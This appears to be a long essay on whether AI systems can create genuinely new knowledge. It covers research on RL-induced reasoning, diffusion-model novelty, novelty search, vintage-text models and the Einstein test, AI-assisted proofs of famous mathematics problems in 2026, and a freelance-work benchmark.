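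Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found a similar effect when a small Qwen model learned to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model produced short, valid solutions that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. In a simpler system where they could inspect every step, reinforcement learning first strengthened the basic steps and then joined them into shortcuts that the model reused.

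For engineering purposes, a solution is new if a model practically never produces it before training and readily produces it afterwards. A sceptic could say that the original model might have found these solutions with a million attempts, but a program that typed random letters would also find them with unlimited attempts.

Scaffolds make the question harder, because a system may be able to do something that none of its parts can. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a model to use a scaffold that keeps a long text outside the model. The model writes code to split the text and, where necessary, sends the pieces to new copies of itself. In one test, it trained on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and then worked on texts of 2 to 4 million tokens. Without a scaffold, the same model often scored higher on the short training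 tasks but improved much less on the long ones.

Zhang and colleagues think this works because each copy gets a short, familiar problem even when the whole task is new. The model learns to divide up the work, and the copies use abilities they already had. The strategy can also transfer between subjects. Practice at finding documents with a similar writing style made the system better at finding similar mathematical problems.

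The individual copies gain no new abilities, but the system as a whole does. If generality is a matter of breadth, it doesn't much matter which part of the system an ability comes from. Similarly, we say that people can multiply six-digit numbers even though most of them need a pencil to do it.

The broadest form of the critics' third claim, that joining parts adds nothing new, is therefore false. But the combinations that worked used skills the model already had, on tasks with checkable answers. When a necessary skill was missing, combining skills helped much less. Yuan's model failed at Countdown without the basic skills, and He and colleagues saw only modest gains on tasks that required unfamiliar skills, such as geometry in several dimensions. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested both cases in programming. After reinforcement learning, a model could merge simulation skills it had practised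 separately, but it still scored near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as finding motion that repeats perfectly.

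## Experiments on producing new ideas

Combining familiar things is only one way to produce something new. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whose book *The Creative Mind* came out in 1990, distinguished three kinds of creativity:

- *Combinational creativity* joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Early in the twentieth century, for example, physicists pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
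- *Exploratory creativity* finds something new within an existing style or theory. Bach's fugues keep to a form he inherited, but each does something different with it.
- *Transformational creativity* changes the rules of the style or theory, so that people can have ideas they couldn't have had before. Chemists thought of carbon compounds as open chains of atoms until August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that benzene was a ring.

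Boden also distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. A schoolgirl who works out for herself why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees is being creative, although Euclid proved it long before her. With this distinction, experimenters can test a machine on discoveries that people have already made.

The new explanations that Deutsch cares about most, such as relativity, are transformational. Experiments on combination and exploration therefore answer him only in part.

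### New pictures from old patches

The best-understood way for machines to produce something new is to combine existing elements. Engineers train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, by adding random noise to photographs, and the model learns to estimate what was underneath. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

In theory, this should never produce anything new. For a fixed set of training pictures, the best possible estimate of the original is

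estimate = Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

Here y is the noisy picture, xᵢ is the i-th training picture and σ is the amount of noise. As σ shrinks, the training picture nearest to y gets almost all the weight. A network that performed its training task perfectly would therefore copy a picture from its training data, but real generators make new pictures.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024), Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli explained why one class of networks can produce new pictures. A convolutional network calculates each pixel from a small neighbourhood and applies the same rule all over the picture. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best noise remover that obeys those two restrictions. It matches each small patch to patches from the training pictures, ignoring distant parts of the image, so the result is a mosaic. If a picture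 had only four patches and each could come from any of 1,000 photographs, there would be a trillion possible mosaics. Real patches overlap and have to match where they overlap, which rules out most of these but leaves a great many.

Given the same starting noise as small trained networks, the theory predicted the pictures they would make, with a median r² of about 0.9 or higher (1 would be perfect) on several standard image collections. It also explains the extra sleeves and fingers in such pictures, because no patch depends on how many sleeves there are elsewhere. It was less accurate for networks with attention, which connects distant parts of a picture.

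Engineers built diffusion models before anyone could explain why they produce new images. Ganguli had helped to invent the models in 2015, and millions of people were using image generators by 2022. Kamb and Ganguli write that understanding has lagged well behind capabilities. The novelty turned out to depend on the network's inability to do its training task perfectly. Deutsch could fairly answer that a mosaic doesn't explain anything. But the case is a counterexample to the general principle that people must understand a kind of novelty before they can build a machine that produces it.

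### What next-word training misses

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced small tasks that need either new connections or new patterns. In one, a hidden family tree links parents to children. Each training example lists two siblings and then their parent, and the model has to produce new trios that fit the tree. The researchers counted only answers that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. If 300 of a model's 1,000 answers broke the rules, 400 were copied from the training data and 100 were repeats, it would score 20%.

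The sensible way to invent a trio is to choose a parent and then two of its children, but the answer has to list the children first. In ordinary training, the network is given the correct children before it predicts the parent, so it can learn to look up their parent and gets little practice at choosing one in advance. Nagarajan and colleagues call this kind of training myopic and argue that it also leads to too much memorising. Networks trained to predict several tokens together, without being given the correct earlier ones, produced more varied and original answers. Adding random material to the prompt worked about as well as the usual method of adding randomness when the model picks each word.

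The networks were small, the largest having about 2 billion weights, and they answered without writing out intermediate steps. A current reasoning model can avoid the problem by writing down a parent before it starts its answer. The experiment remains a good criticism of next-word training used alone, but developers no longer rely on that training alone for hard problems.

Training data also affect how often a model correctly guesses facts it has never read. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) builds on an old statistical method for estimating what a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 7 of them belong to species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 7% chance that the next bird will belong to a new species. Similarly, if many facts appear exactly once in the training data, many others probably don't appear at all.

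The researchers trained models from two families on data with different proportions of these one-off facts. They then asked the models for results that had come out after their knowledge cutoffs, and counted only exact matches. The models trained on more one-off facts made more discoveries. Earlier work had used the same statistics to explain why models make things up. The connection makes sense, because a model that only repeated what it had read would neither invent false facts nor discover true ones. But a model that guesses still needs a way to find out which guesses are wrong.

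### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

Exploration can fail because the explorer is trying too hard to reach a particular place. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this with simulated robots in their 2011 paper "Abandoning Objectives". They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce small neural networks that steered the robots through mazes. In one version, the algorithm kept the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit. The harder maze had dead ends near the exit, and the route out led away from it at first, so robots that got closer to the exit mostly got stuck.

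In the other version, called novelty search, getting closer to the exit earned nothing. A network did well if its robot finished somewhere unusual:

novelty = average distance from the robot's final position to the k most similar final positions so far

On an easier maze, rewarding progress and rewarding novelty both worked, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. On the harder maze, rewarding progress produced a solution in 3 of 40 runs, and rewarding novelty did so in 39. Keeping networks at random succeeded in 4 runs, so rewarding progress did no better than random selection.

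Novelty is a fixed test that doesn't specify the solution, like a proof checker or Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress, so this result also counts against Deutsch's objection to such tests. But Lehman and Stanley had chosen to measure the difference between two behaviours by their final positions, which was very helpful in a maze. Nobody has an equally good measure of the distance between two scientific theories.

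Novelty search also needs a space small enough to explore. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, the robots could wander outside and find new places forever, and only 5 of 100 runs reached the exit.

Later systems usually reward both quality and variety. AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to rewrite programs and keeps a varied collection of good ones to build on. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. Systems like this solve problems better than the maze robots did, but they also confirm that variety helps the search.

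### Move 37

The most famous example of machine creativity is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its 2016 Go match against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win the game.

AlphaGo had one network that suggested moves, trained first on human games, and another that estimated who was winning. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of anyone playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. A system that only imitated experts would have passed over it. AlphaGo chose it because its search, guided by practice against itself, found that the move led to good positions. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a machine until he saw this move, and concluded, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

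Move 37 was impressive because it was good as well as improbable, whereas most legal moves in Go are improbable and bad. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, told MIT Technology Review that he considered the move creative because it lay outside the way people had learned to play over thousands of years. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which he won, was just as unlikely.

In Boden's terms, AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is exploratory, because it didn't change the rules of Go, though it may have changed how people think about the game. The move is also long out of date as evidence about Go programs. AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and won 100 games to nil against the version that had played Lee.

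Later games also showed how little such programs may understand. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, a leading Go program. He used a trick discovered by another program, slowly surrounding a group of stones while playing distracting moves elsewhere on the board. A human expert would have seen the danger. KataGo explored possible moves brilliantly without having anything like a general explanation of what makes a group of stones safe.

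### Research ideas, before and after the work

Research ideas are harder to judge than Go moves because an idea can impress people and still fail. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si and colleagues compared a language model's ideas with those of experts in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Software built around the model retrieved papers, had the model generate 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. The researchers put all the proposals into the same format and style. Then 79 experts reviewed 49 human ideas, 49 AI ideas and 49 AI ideas that a person had picked from the model's output, without knowing where each idea came from.

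The reviewers gave the AI ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. They rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible, but that difference could have been due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the experts' best, because most of the experts thought them up for the study. Only about 200 of every 4,000 rough ideas the model produced were distinct.

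Si and colleagues then had people carry the ideas out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each received one idea at random and spent more than 100 hours on it, and experts reviewed the finished projects blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) collects the changes in score:

| Rating | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
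| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the work began, reviewers rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas for expected effectiveness (6.00 versus 4.83). Afterwards the human ideas scored higher (4.78 versus 4.13), although with so few projects that reversal could be due to chance. Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four ratings, and the difference was statistically significant on each.

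The model was good at producing ideas that sounded new and promising, perhaps as expected after training on so many research papers. It was less good at producing ideas that held up in experiments. In Popper's terms, the model produced conjectures, and testing them was a form of criticism.

The scores are for a model from 2024. Developers have since built agents that run their own experiments and can discard many of their bad ideas before anyone reviews them. The 2024 result is therefore a poor guide to what the best systems can do, and could overstate or understate their ability. An expert's opinion of an untested idea is still weak evidence that the idea is good, even when a newer model produced it.

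### Changing the approach

*OMEGA* adapts Boden's three kinds of creativity to mathematics and tests whether training on some problems helps with others. Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems. Compositional problems require combining two methods, such as finding greatest common divisors and finding polynomial roots. Transformative problems require a different way of thinking.

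One training problem is to count the different five-letter words that can be formed from three c's, two a's and two t's. The obvious method is to list the possible numbers of each letter and add up the arrangements, which gives 130. For six-letter words there is a neater method, which a solver who only knows how to list cases may never think of. Every six-letter word leaves one letter over, and adding that letter to the end makes a seven-letter word. Each seven-letter word comes from only one six-letter word, so there are as many six-letter words as seven-letter words, which is 7! / (3! × 2! × 2!) = 210.

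The researchers used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models on problems from areas including geometry, algebra and logic. Training on 1,000 problems raised accuracy on logic puzzles of familiar difficulty from 30% to 91%, and the model solved 53% of harder puzzles. Training helped much less on problems that required combining methods, and little or not at all on problems that needed a new approach.

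*OMEGA* also found that the leading models of early 2025 did worse as problems grew more complex. That no longer describes the best models, given the AI proofs of 2026. The training result is harder to overturn, because testing it requires knowing which methods a model has practised, and outsiders don't know that about commercial models. However, "transformative" is too strong a word for the six-letter trick. For centuries, teachers have shown students how to work backwards, and needing to be shown doesn't mean a student lacks general intelligence.

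### Could a machine invent Go?

Hassabis ranks creativity in three tiers: interpolation, extrapolation and invention. Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, trace this scale to a 2023 panel at MIT. In his 2026 essay, Hassabis calls move 37 a glimpse of original thinking and says true invention would mean coming up with a game as deep and elegant as Go. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* quotes him as saying that present systems are still "pretty far away" from that.

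Machines can already invent playable games. Cameron Browne's program Ludi recombined rules from existing games, played the resulting games against itself and scored them on qualities such as drama and uncertainty. In 2007 it produced Yavalath, in which a player wins by getting four stones in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. A publisher put Yavalath on sale. It is a clever game, but it isn't regarded as comparable to Go.

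Part of the judging can be automated too. In 2020 a DeepMind team that included Hassabis worked with Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, on nine variants of chess, including one without castling. AlphaZero taught itself each variant, and its games showed how often they ended in draws and how the value of the pieces changed. People chose the new rules, but AlphaZero did in days the testing that would have taken human players years. A program could also roughly measure a game's depth by checking whether better players keep beating weaker ones over many levels of skill. Elegance is harder to measure, and players took centuries to find out how much there was to Go.

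### The Einstein test

Hassabis proposed a more definite test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that he suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said, "If that is possible, that would be AGI."

The machine would start with a lot of relevant knowledge. By 1911 physicists had special relativity and Hermann Minkowski's description of space and time as a single four-dimensional whole. Mathematicians had worked out how to describe curved spaces. Einstein had argued that someone in a closed box couldn't tell gravity from acceleration. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted. The missing idea was that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Einstein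 still needed years to turn that idea into equations, and the ones he published in 1913 were wrong.

Passing the test would be excellent evidence of transformational creativity. If the machine had learned by ordinary training, a pass would also count against the need for a theory of creativity, as Altman's imagined GPT-8 would. But it wouldn't show that the machine had the full range of human cognitive abilities, which Hassabis's own definition requires. A failure wouldn't show that a machine was below human level, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

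In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026), one of Hassabis's colleagues, argues that language models cannot pass the test because they have no mechanism for abduction, which generates a new explanatory hypothesis. He thinks AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction. In his view, Einstein had too few observations for either induction or Schmidhuber's compression to explain what Einstein did.

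I think Zahavy overstates how little evidence Einstein had. Every falling object was evidence that bodies of different weights fall alike, and by 1890 Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to about one part in 20 million. Newton's theory has to assume this coincidence, while general relativity explains it. Zahavy is right that no amount of such data supplies the idea of curvature. But his claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of the jump to such an idea rests on a historical case, without an experiment on the models. He proposes a world model that would give a system some physical experience to reason from, and researchers could test that.

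### Models trained on old text

Several groups have begun to train models only on text from the past. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) summarises a *Nature* feature on their results, which were mostly failures. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and relativity. He described experiments to it, such as those on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Once, the model suggested that light breaks up into a great number of independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it didn't develop the idea. Most of its answers sounded like old physics but didn't make sense of the experiment.

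Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a larger model, talkie, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. They tested whether it could write programs in a modern programming language, which didn't exist in 1930. After seeing a few example programs, talkie wrote some correct ones, all of them either one line long or small changes to the examples. For example, given a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It did far worse than a model trained on the web, and vintage models improved slowly at this test as they grew.

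Another way to keep a model from remembering the answer is to train it on numbers alone. 张 also reports an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues, who trained a model on the orbits of imaginary planets that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of finding the single law behind them, it arrived at a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system. Like the harbour authorities with their fitted waves, it could make predictions without being able to explain them.

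These experiments don't settle whether AI can pass the Einstein test. The orbit model was not trained on physics books, and the models trained on old text were far weaker than the best systems of 2026.

### Leaks from the future

To run the test properly, researchers have to keep everything learned after 1911 out of the training data. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that prompting a modern model to act as if it had an earlier cutoff doesn't reliably remove later knowledge.

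Training from scratch on old text works better, but later facts still get in. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) built TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion weights and a cutoff of 1913. They asked it and other old-text models about 1,744 historical events, some before each model's cutoff and some after. The table shows how often each model gave correct information that wasn't in the question.

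| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The models with the most knowledge of the past also leaked the most, so a model good enough to attempt general relativity might leak more than these small amounts. For talkie, 0.9% of the later events is about nine events. Leaks that small hardly matter for a history quiz, but one paragraph from a later encyclopedia could reveal general relativity.

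Some of the leaks are hard to spot. Text about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 got into TypewriterLM's training data because a library had catalogued a long-running series under the year it began. Modern text can also enter through a new introduction to an old book. Chat training can also bring in modern ideas. Levine and colleagues used Claude to judge talkie's answers, and Hla, working alone, trained GPT-1900 on answers from a modern model. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes a stricter version, made because the standard one was trained on some text from after 1900.

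Researchers can also disguise a discovery instead of hiding it. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, turns landmark results into puzzles that avoid the field's technical terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested how much difference a disguise makes. A model with 20 billion weights had to identify which of two theories reinterpreted the known facts, for example Einstein's relativity or Hendrik Lorentz's older ether theory. Guessing would score 50%.

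| Episode | Real names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy | 67% | 42% |
| Two made-up episodes | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The model still did well on relativity after the disguise because the formula is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. But accuracy also collapsed on the made-up episodes, which the model can't have read about, so the results don't show that it had only remembered the history and couldn't do the reasoning. The names must have carried some meaning that helped it reason, so a disguise meant to make a problem fair can also make it unfairly hard.

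### Too little text, and too much hindsight

There may not be enough old text to train a strong model. TypewriterLM had 54 billion tokens, while Chinchilla, a 2022 model, had about 26 times as many. Only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text came from its collection of Royal Society papers, though its general books included some science. TypewriterLM and talkie were both trained almost entirely on English text, but Einstein published in German, and a central paper on the mathematics of curved space was in French.

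The quality of the text is also poor, because computers make many mistakes when they transcribe scanned pages of old books. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on transcriptions by people. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription software is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts. The team thinks it could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Nobody would expect the original ChatGPT to discover general relativity, so the shortage of text would be enough to explain why a model of that size failed to do so.

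Even with perfect data, the people running the test know the answer, and this affects both what they give the model and how they score it. Hla gave his model Einstein's thought experiment about a lift, which was one of the most important steps towards general relativity. Someone in 1911 wouldn't have known which of the many puzzles in physics to choose. In scoring, if a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing something that sounds like a photon, and a researcher reads 1,000 answers, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The researcher would notice that answer because they know about photons, but a physicist in 1900 would have seen only an odd remark among 999 others.

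A fairer test would make the model choose its own best answer and derive a number from it. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the Sun's gravity should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds. His finished theory of 1915 gave about twice that, a figure the model couldn't have copied from anything he had published by 1911.

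## What AI systems in use show

The Einstein test is hard to run because the answer has been in print for a century. Unsolved problems avoid this difficulty because they have no published answer to copy. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, though their builders had no agreed theory of creativity. This is the best evidence so far that a machine can produce new knowledge before anyone has such a theory.

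### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p is its pressure, ν is its viscosity (internal friction) and f is an outside force such as gravity. The first equation is Newton's second law, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right. The second means the fluid can't be squeezed into a smaller volume.

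Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations of fluid motion allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. A real fluid can't, because it consists of molecules, so such a "blowup" would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Under Charles Fefferman's official statement of the problem, a proof of any one of four claims would win the prize. Claims A and B are that the flow always stays smooth when no outside force acts on it, and claims C and D are that it can blow up under a smooth outside force.

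The problem is still hard when a force is allowed. You could put any flow that speeds up without limit into the equation and call whatever is left over f, but that force will normally grow without limit too. The hard part is designing a flow whose acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all become enormous yet cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth.

Two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had done much of the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that they built an infinite sequence of flows, or "layers", none of which blows up, and combined them into one that does. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was messy, so their method did not meet the prize's requirements.

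OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company used AI agents to work on the Millennium problems. On 1 September OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of them. It was training a new internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and decided to try it on every Millennium problem still open. Copies of the model worked in groups as agents that could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of each problem.

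The staff also set easier problems, including blowup in the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, without adding an external force to the equations. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof of versions C and D.

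In their solution, a fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. The centre speeds up without limit as it shrinks, but the total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, the language for computer-checked mathematics. People still had to check that the Lean statement was the one they meant to prove.

The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, about 13 million per agent. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

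### Where the method came from

About twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a blowup in the Euler equations under a smooth force. They too had started from the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and they had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's. A false rumour that they had solved Navier–Stokes had prompted OpenAI's effort.

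According to Quanta Magazine, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents may have had access to this unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the work before its release, or that anyone looked up user data to solve the problem. It says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. According to Live Science, OpenAI also says Buckmaster's prompts from the two preceding months could not have influenced the model. If so, the Euler proof, which the pair had checked in Lean by 22 August, came too late to be in the training data. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats the dispute as a question of whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

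The arguments on both sides are reasonable. Few mathematicians were studying the version with an outside force, so OpenAI's success there just after hearing the rumour is suspicious. But OpenAI gave its agents all four versions, and anyone could read the papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. And OpenAI's Euler proof used no outside force, so it proved a different theorem from Buckmaster and Alpöge's.

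The dispute matters less to the question of whether machines can produce something new than it does to the people involved. Buckmaster said that a language model had generated the first version of his and Alpöge's Euler proof, which he called "the most horrendous I have ever read". So even if OpenAI's agents did benefit from the pair's drafts, a language model had produced much of what helped them. On either account, people invented the strategy of layers, and AI systems did much of the work of getting from a messy force to a smooth one.

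### Objections to the result

Some mathematicians thought OpenAI had solved the wrong problem. Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* explains that most experts wanted to know whether a fluid can blow up by itself, without a specially designed force. Within two weeks, three mathematicians proved that OpenAI's blowup disappears if the force is removed. "The Clay problem is settled," said Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, but he thought the main problem was not.

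That objection was right in September, but it held only until 20 November, when Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force, as Terence Tao reported on his blog. They used AI heavily for this proof too. OpenAI's method could not be extended to this case, so the mathematicians or the AI had to find a different one. Because two mathematicians were closely involved, however, the result is weaker evidence than OpenAI's of what models can do with little guidance.

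Mathematicians have also complained that the September proof didn't help people understand fluids. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, found it very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, according to Landymore (2026), in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved One of the*. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much".

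This complaint is more relevant to Deutsch's argument, because he cares about explanations and a proof can be correct without explaining much. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases, and mathematicians made similar complaints about that proof. It was still new knowledge, because nobody had known whether the claim was true. The Navier–Stokes proof is less opaque than a list of cases, since it provides a flow that people can picture and study. I think the Navier–Stokes proof shows that a machine can produce new knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that a machine can produce a good explanation.

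### Riemann, invariant subspaces and elliptic curves

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula estimates 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error there can't be more than about 550, and a similar limit holds however far you count. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026. Here too a mathematician was closely involved, and Bernhard Riemann had made the original conjecture.

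In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples. An invariant subspace is a smaller part of the space whose points stay within it, like the axis of a spinning globe. The problem was whether every well-behaved operator on a Hilbert space, a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space, has an invariant subspace. The model constructed one that doesn't, in a five-page paper signed by Claude. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reports that the model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer checks. People had built operators like this for other infinite-dimensional spaces decades earlier, so the model didn't have to come up with the idea of looking for one.

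Progress on elliptic curves depended even more on an old idea. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The line that just touches the curve at this point meets it again at x = 129/100, where y is also a fraction. You can get every solution in fractions from the first one by drawing more lines. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points it needs, so this curve has rank 1.

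Mathematicians don't know whether there is a limit to how high the rank of an elliptic curve can go. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record from at least 29 to at least 32. But *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*, a November article in Quanta Magazine, reports that the searches used a technique Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. Getting further with an existing method is exploratory creativity in Boden's terms, and it adds little to the case that machines can invent a new one.

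### Who chose the problems

The astrophysicist Adam Frank thinks people are reading too much into AI's results on hard math problems. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, Frank (2026) calls the results an achievement, "full stop", but makes two objections. The first is that people gave the machines both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. The second is that mathematics follows formal rules, as chess does, while the rest of science depends on experiments in a messy physical world.

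The first objection describes the Navier–Stokes case accurately:

| What people supplied | What the agents supplied |
|---|---|
| The problem, in four versions | A flow that blows up while the force stays smooth |
| Published work, including the method of layers | The details of the argument |
| The choice of Euler as an easier problem | The Euler solution that the later agents started from |
| Decisions about where to send agents and which insights to share | The insights themselves, and the proof in Lean |

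In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, Nestor Guillen (2026) follows a group of social scientists and psychologists who regard language models as a cultural technology, a way for people to use what other people have learned. He suggests that mathematicians should take communal pride when a model comes up with a new idea, because it drew on their work. This is a sensible view of where the material comes from. But Guillen doesn't deny that the idea can be new, and human mathematicians draw on other people's work too.

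Models have needed less help with methods than Frank's first objection suggests. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs among a given number of points can be exactly one unit apart. With four points, for example, you can get five such pairs by joining two equilateral triangles along a side. OpenAI says nobody guided the model step by step, according to BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Model Autonomously Cracks 80-Year Math Problem, Shifting AI Research Stakes*. Anthropic similarly says its model found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input.

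Models also set themselves smaller problems while working on larger ones. OpenAI's staff can't have written instructions for 2.7 million messages, so the agents must have chosen most of the intermediate questions themselves. But people had already asked the larger questions in these cases. Frank notes that OpenAI released more than 300 results at the start of October, and he describes the company's work as a large-scale harvesting of old problems. If Deutsch is right that a thinker chooses its own problems, the mathematical results are poor evidence of general intelligence, however hard the problems were.

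Frank's comparison with chess is less convincing. Computers have been able to follow the rules of logic since the 1950s, but that alone didn't bring anyone close to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. At every step, a mathematician could apply a vast number of rules to a vast number of statements, and the hard part is finding a promising choice when nearly all of them are unhelpful. But Frank is right about the rest of science, which has no equivalent of a proof checker and where reasoning can't replace an experiment that nobody has done.

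### Paid work

An AI system that can prove theorems may still be unable to design a kitchen. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests a much wider range of abilities than theorem proving. It uses 240 real freelance projects from fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis, all of which human professionals had already been paid to complete. An AI agent gets the same brief and files as the professional, and people judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good.

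The best agent in October 2025 succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%. It also reported about 21% for both its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A single general model does these varied projects, so the rise is hard to explain if researchers have only been making better tools for separate subproblems. It's also hard to call 41.3% human breadth, since professionals had completed all of the projects. The index leaves out work that depends on talking to the client or managing a team, and including it might lower the score.

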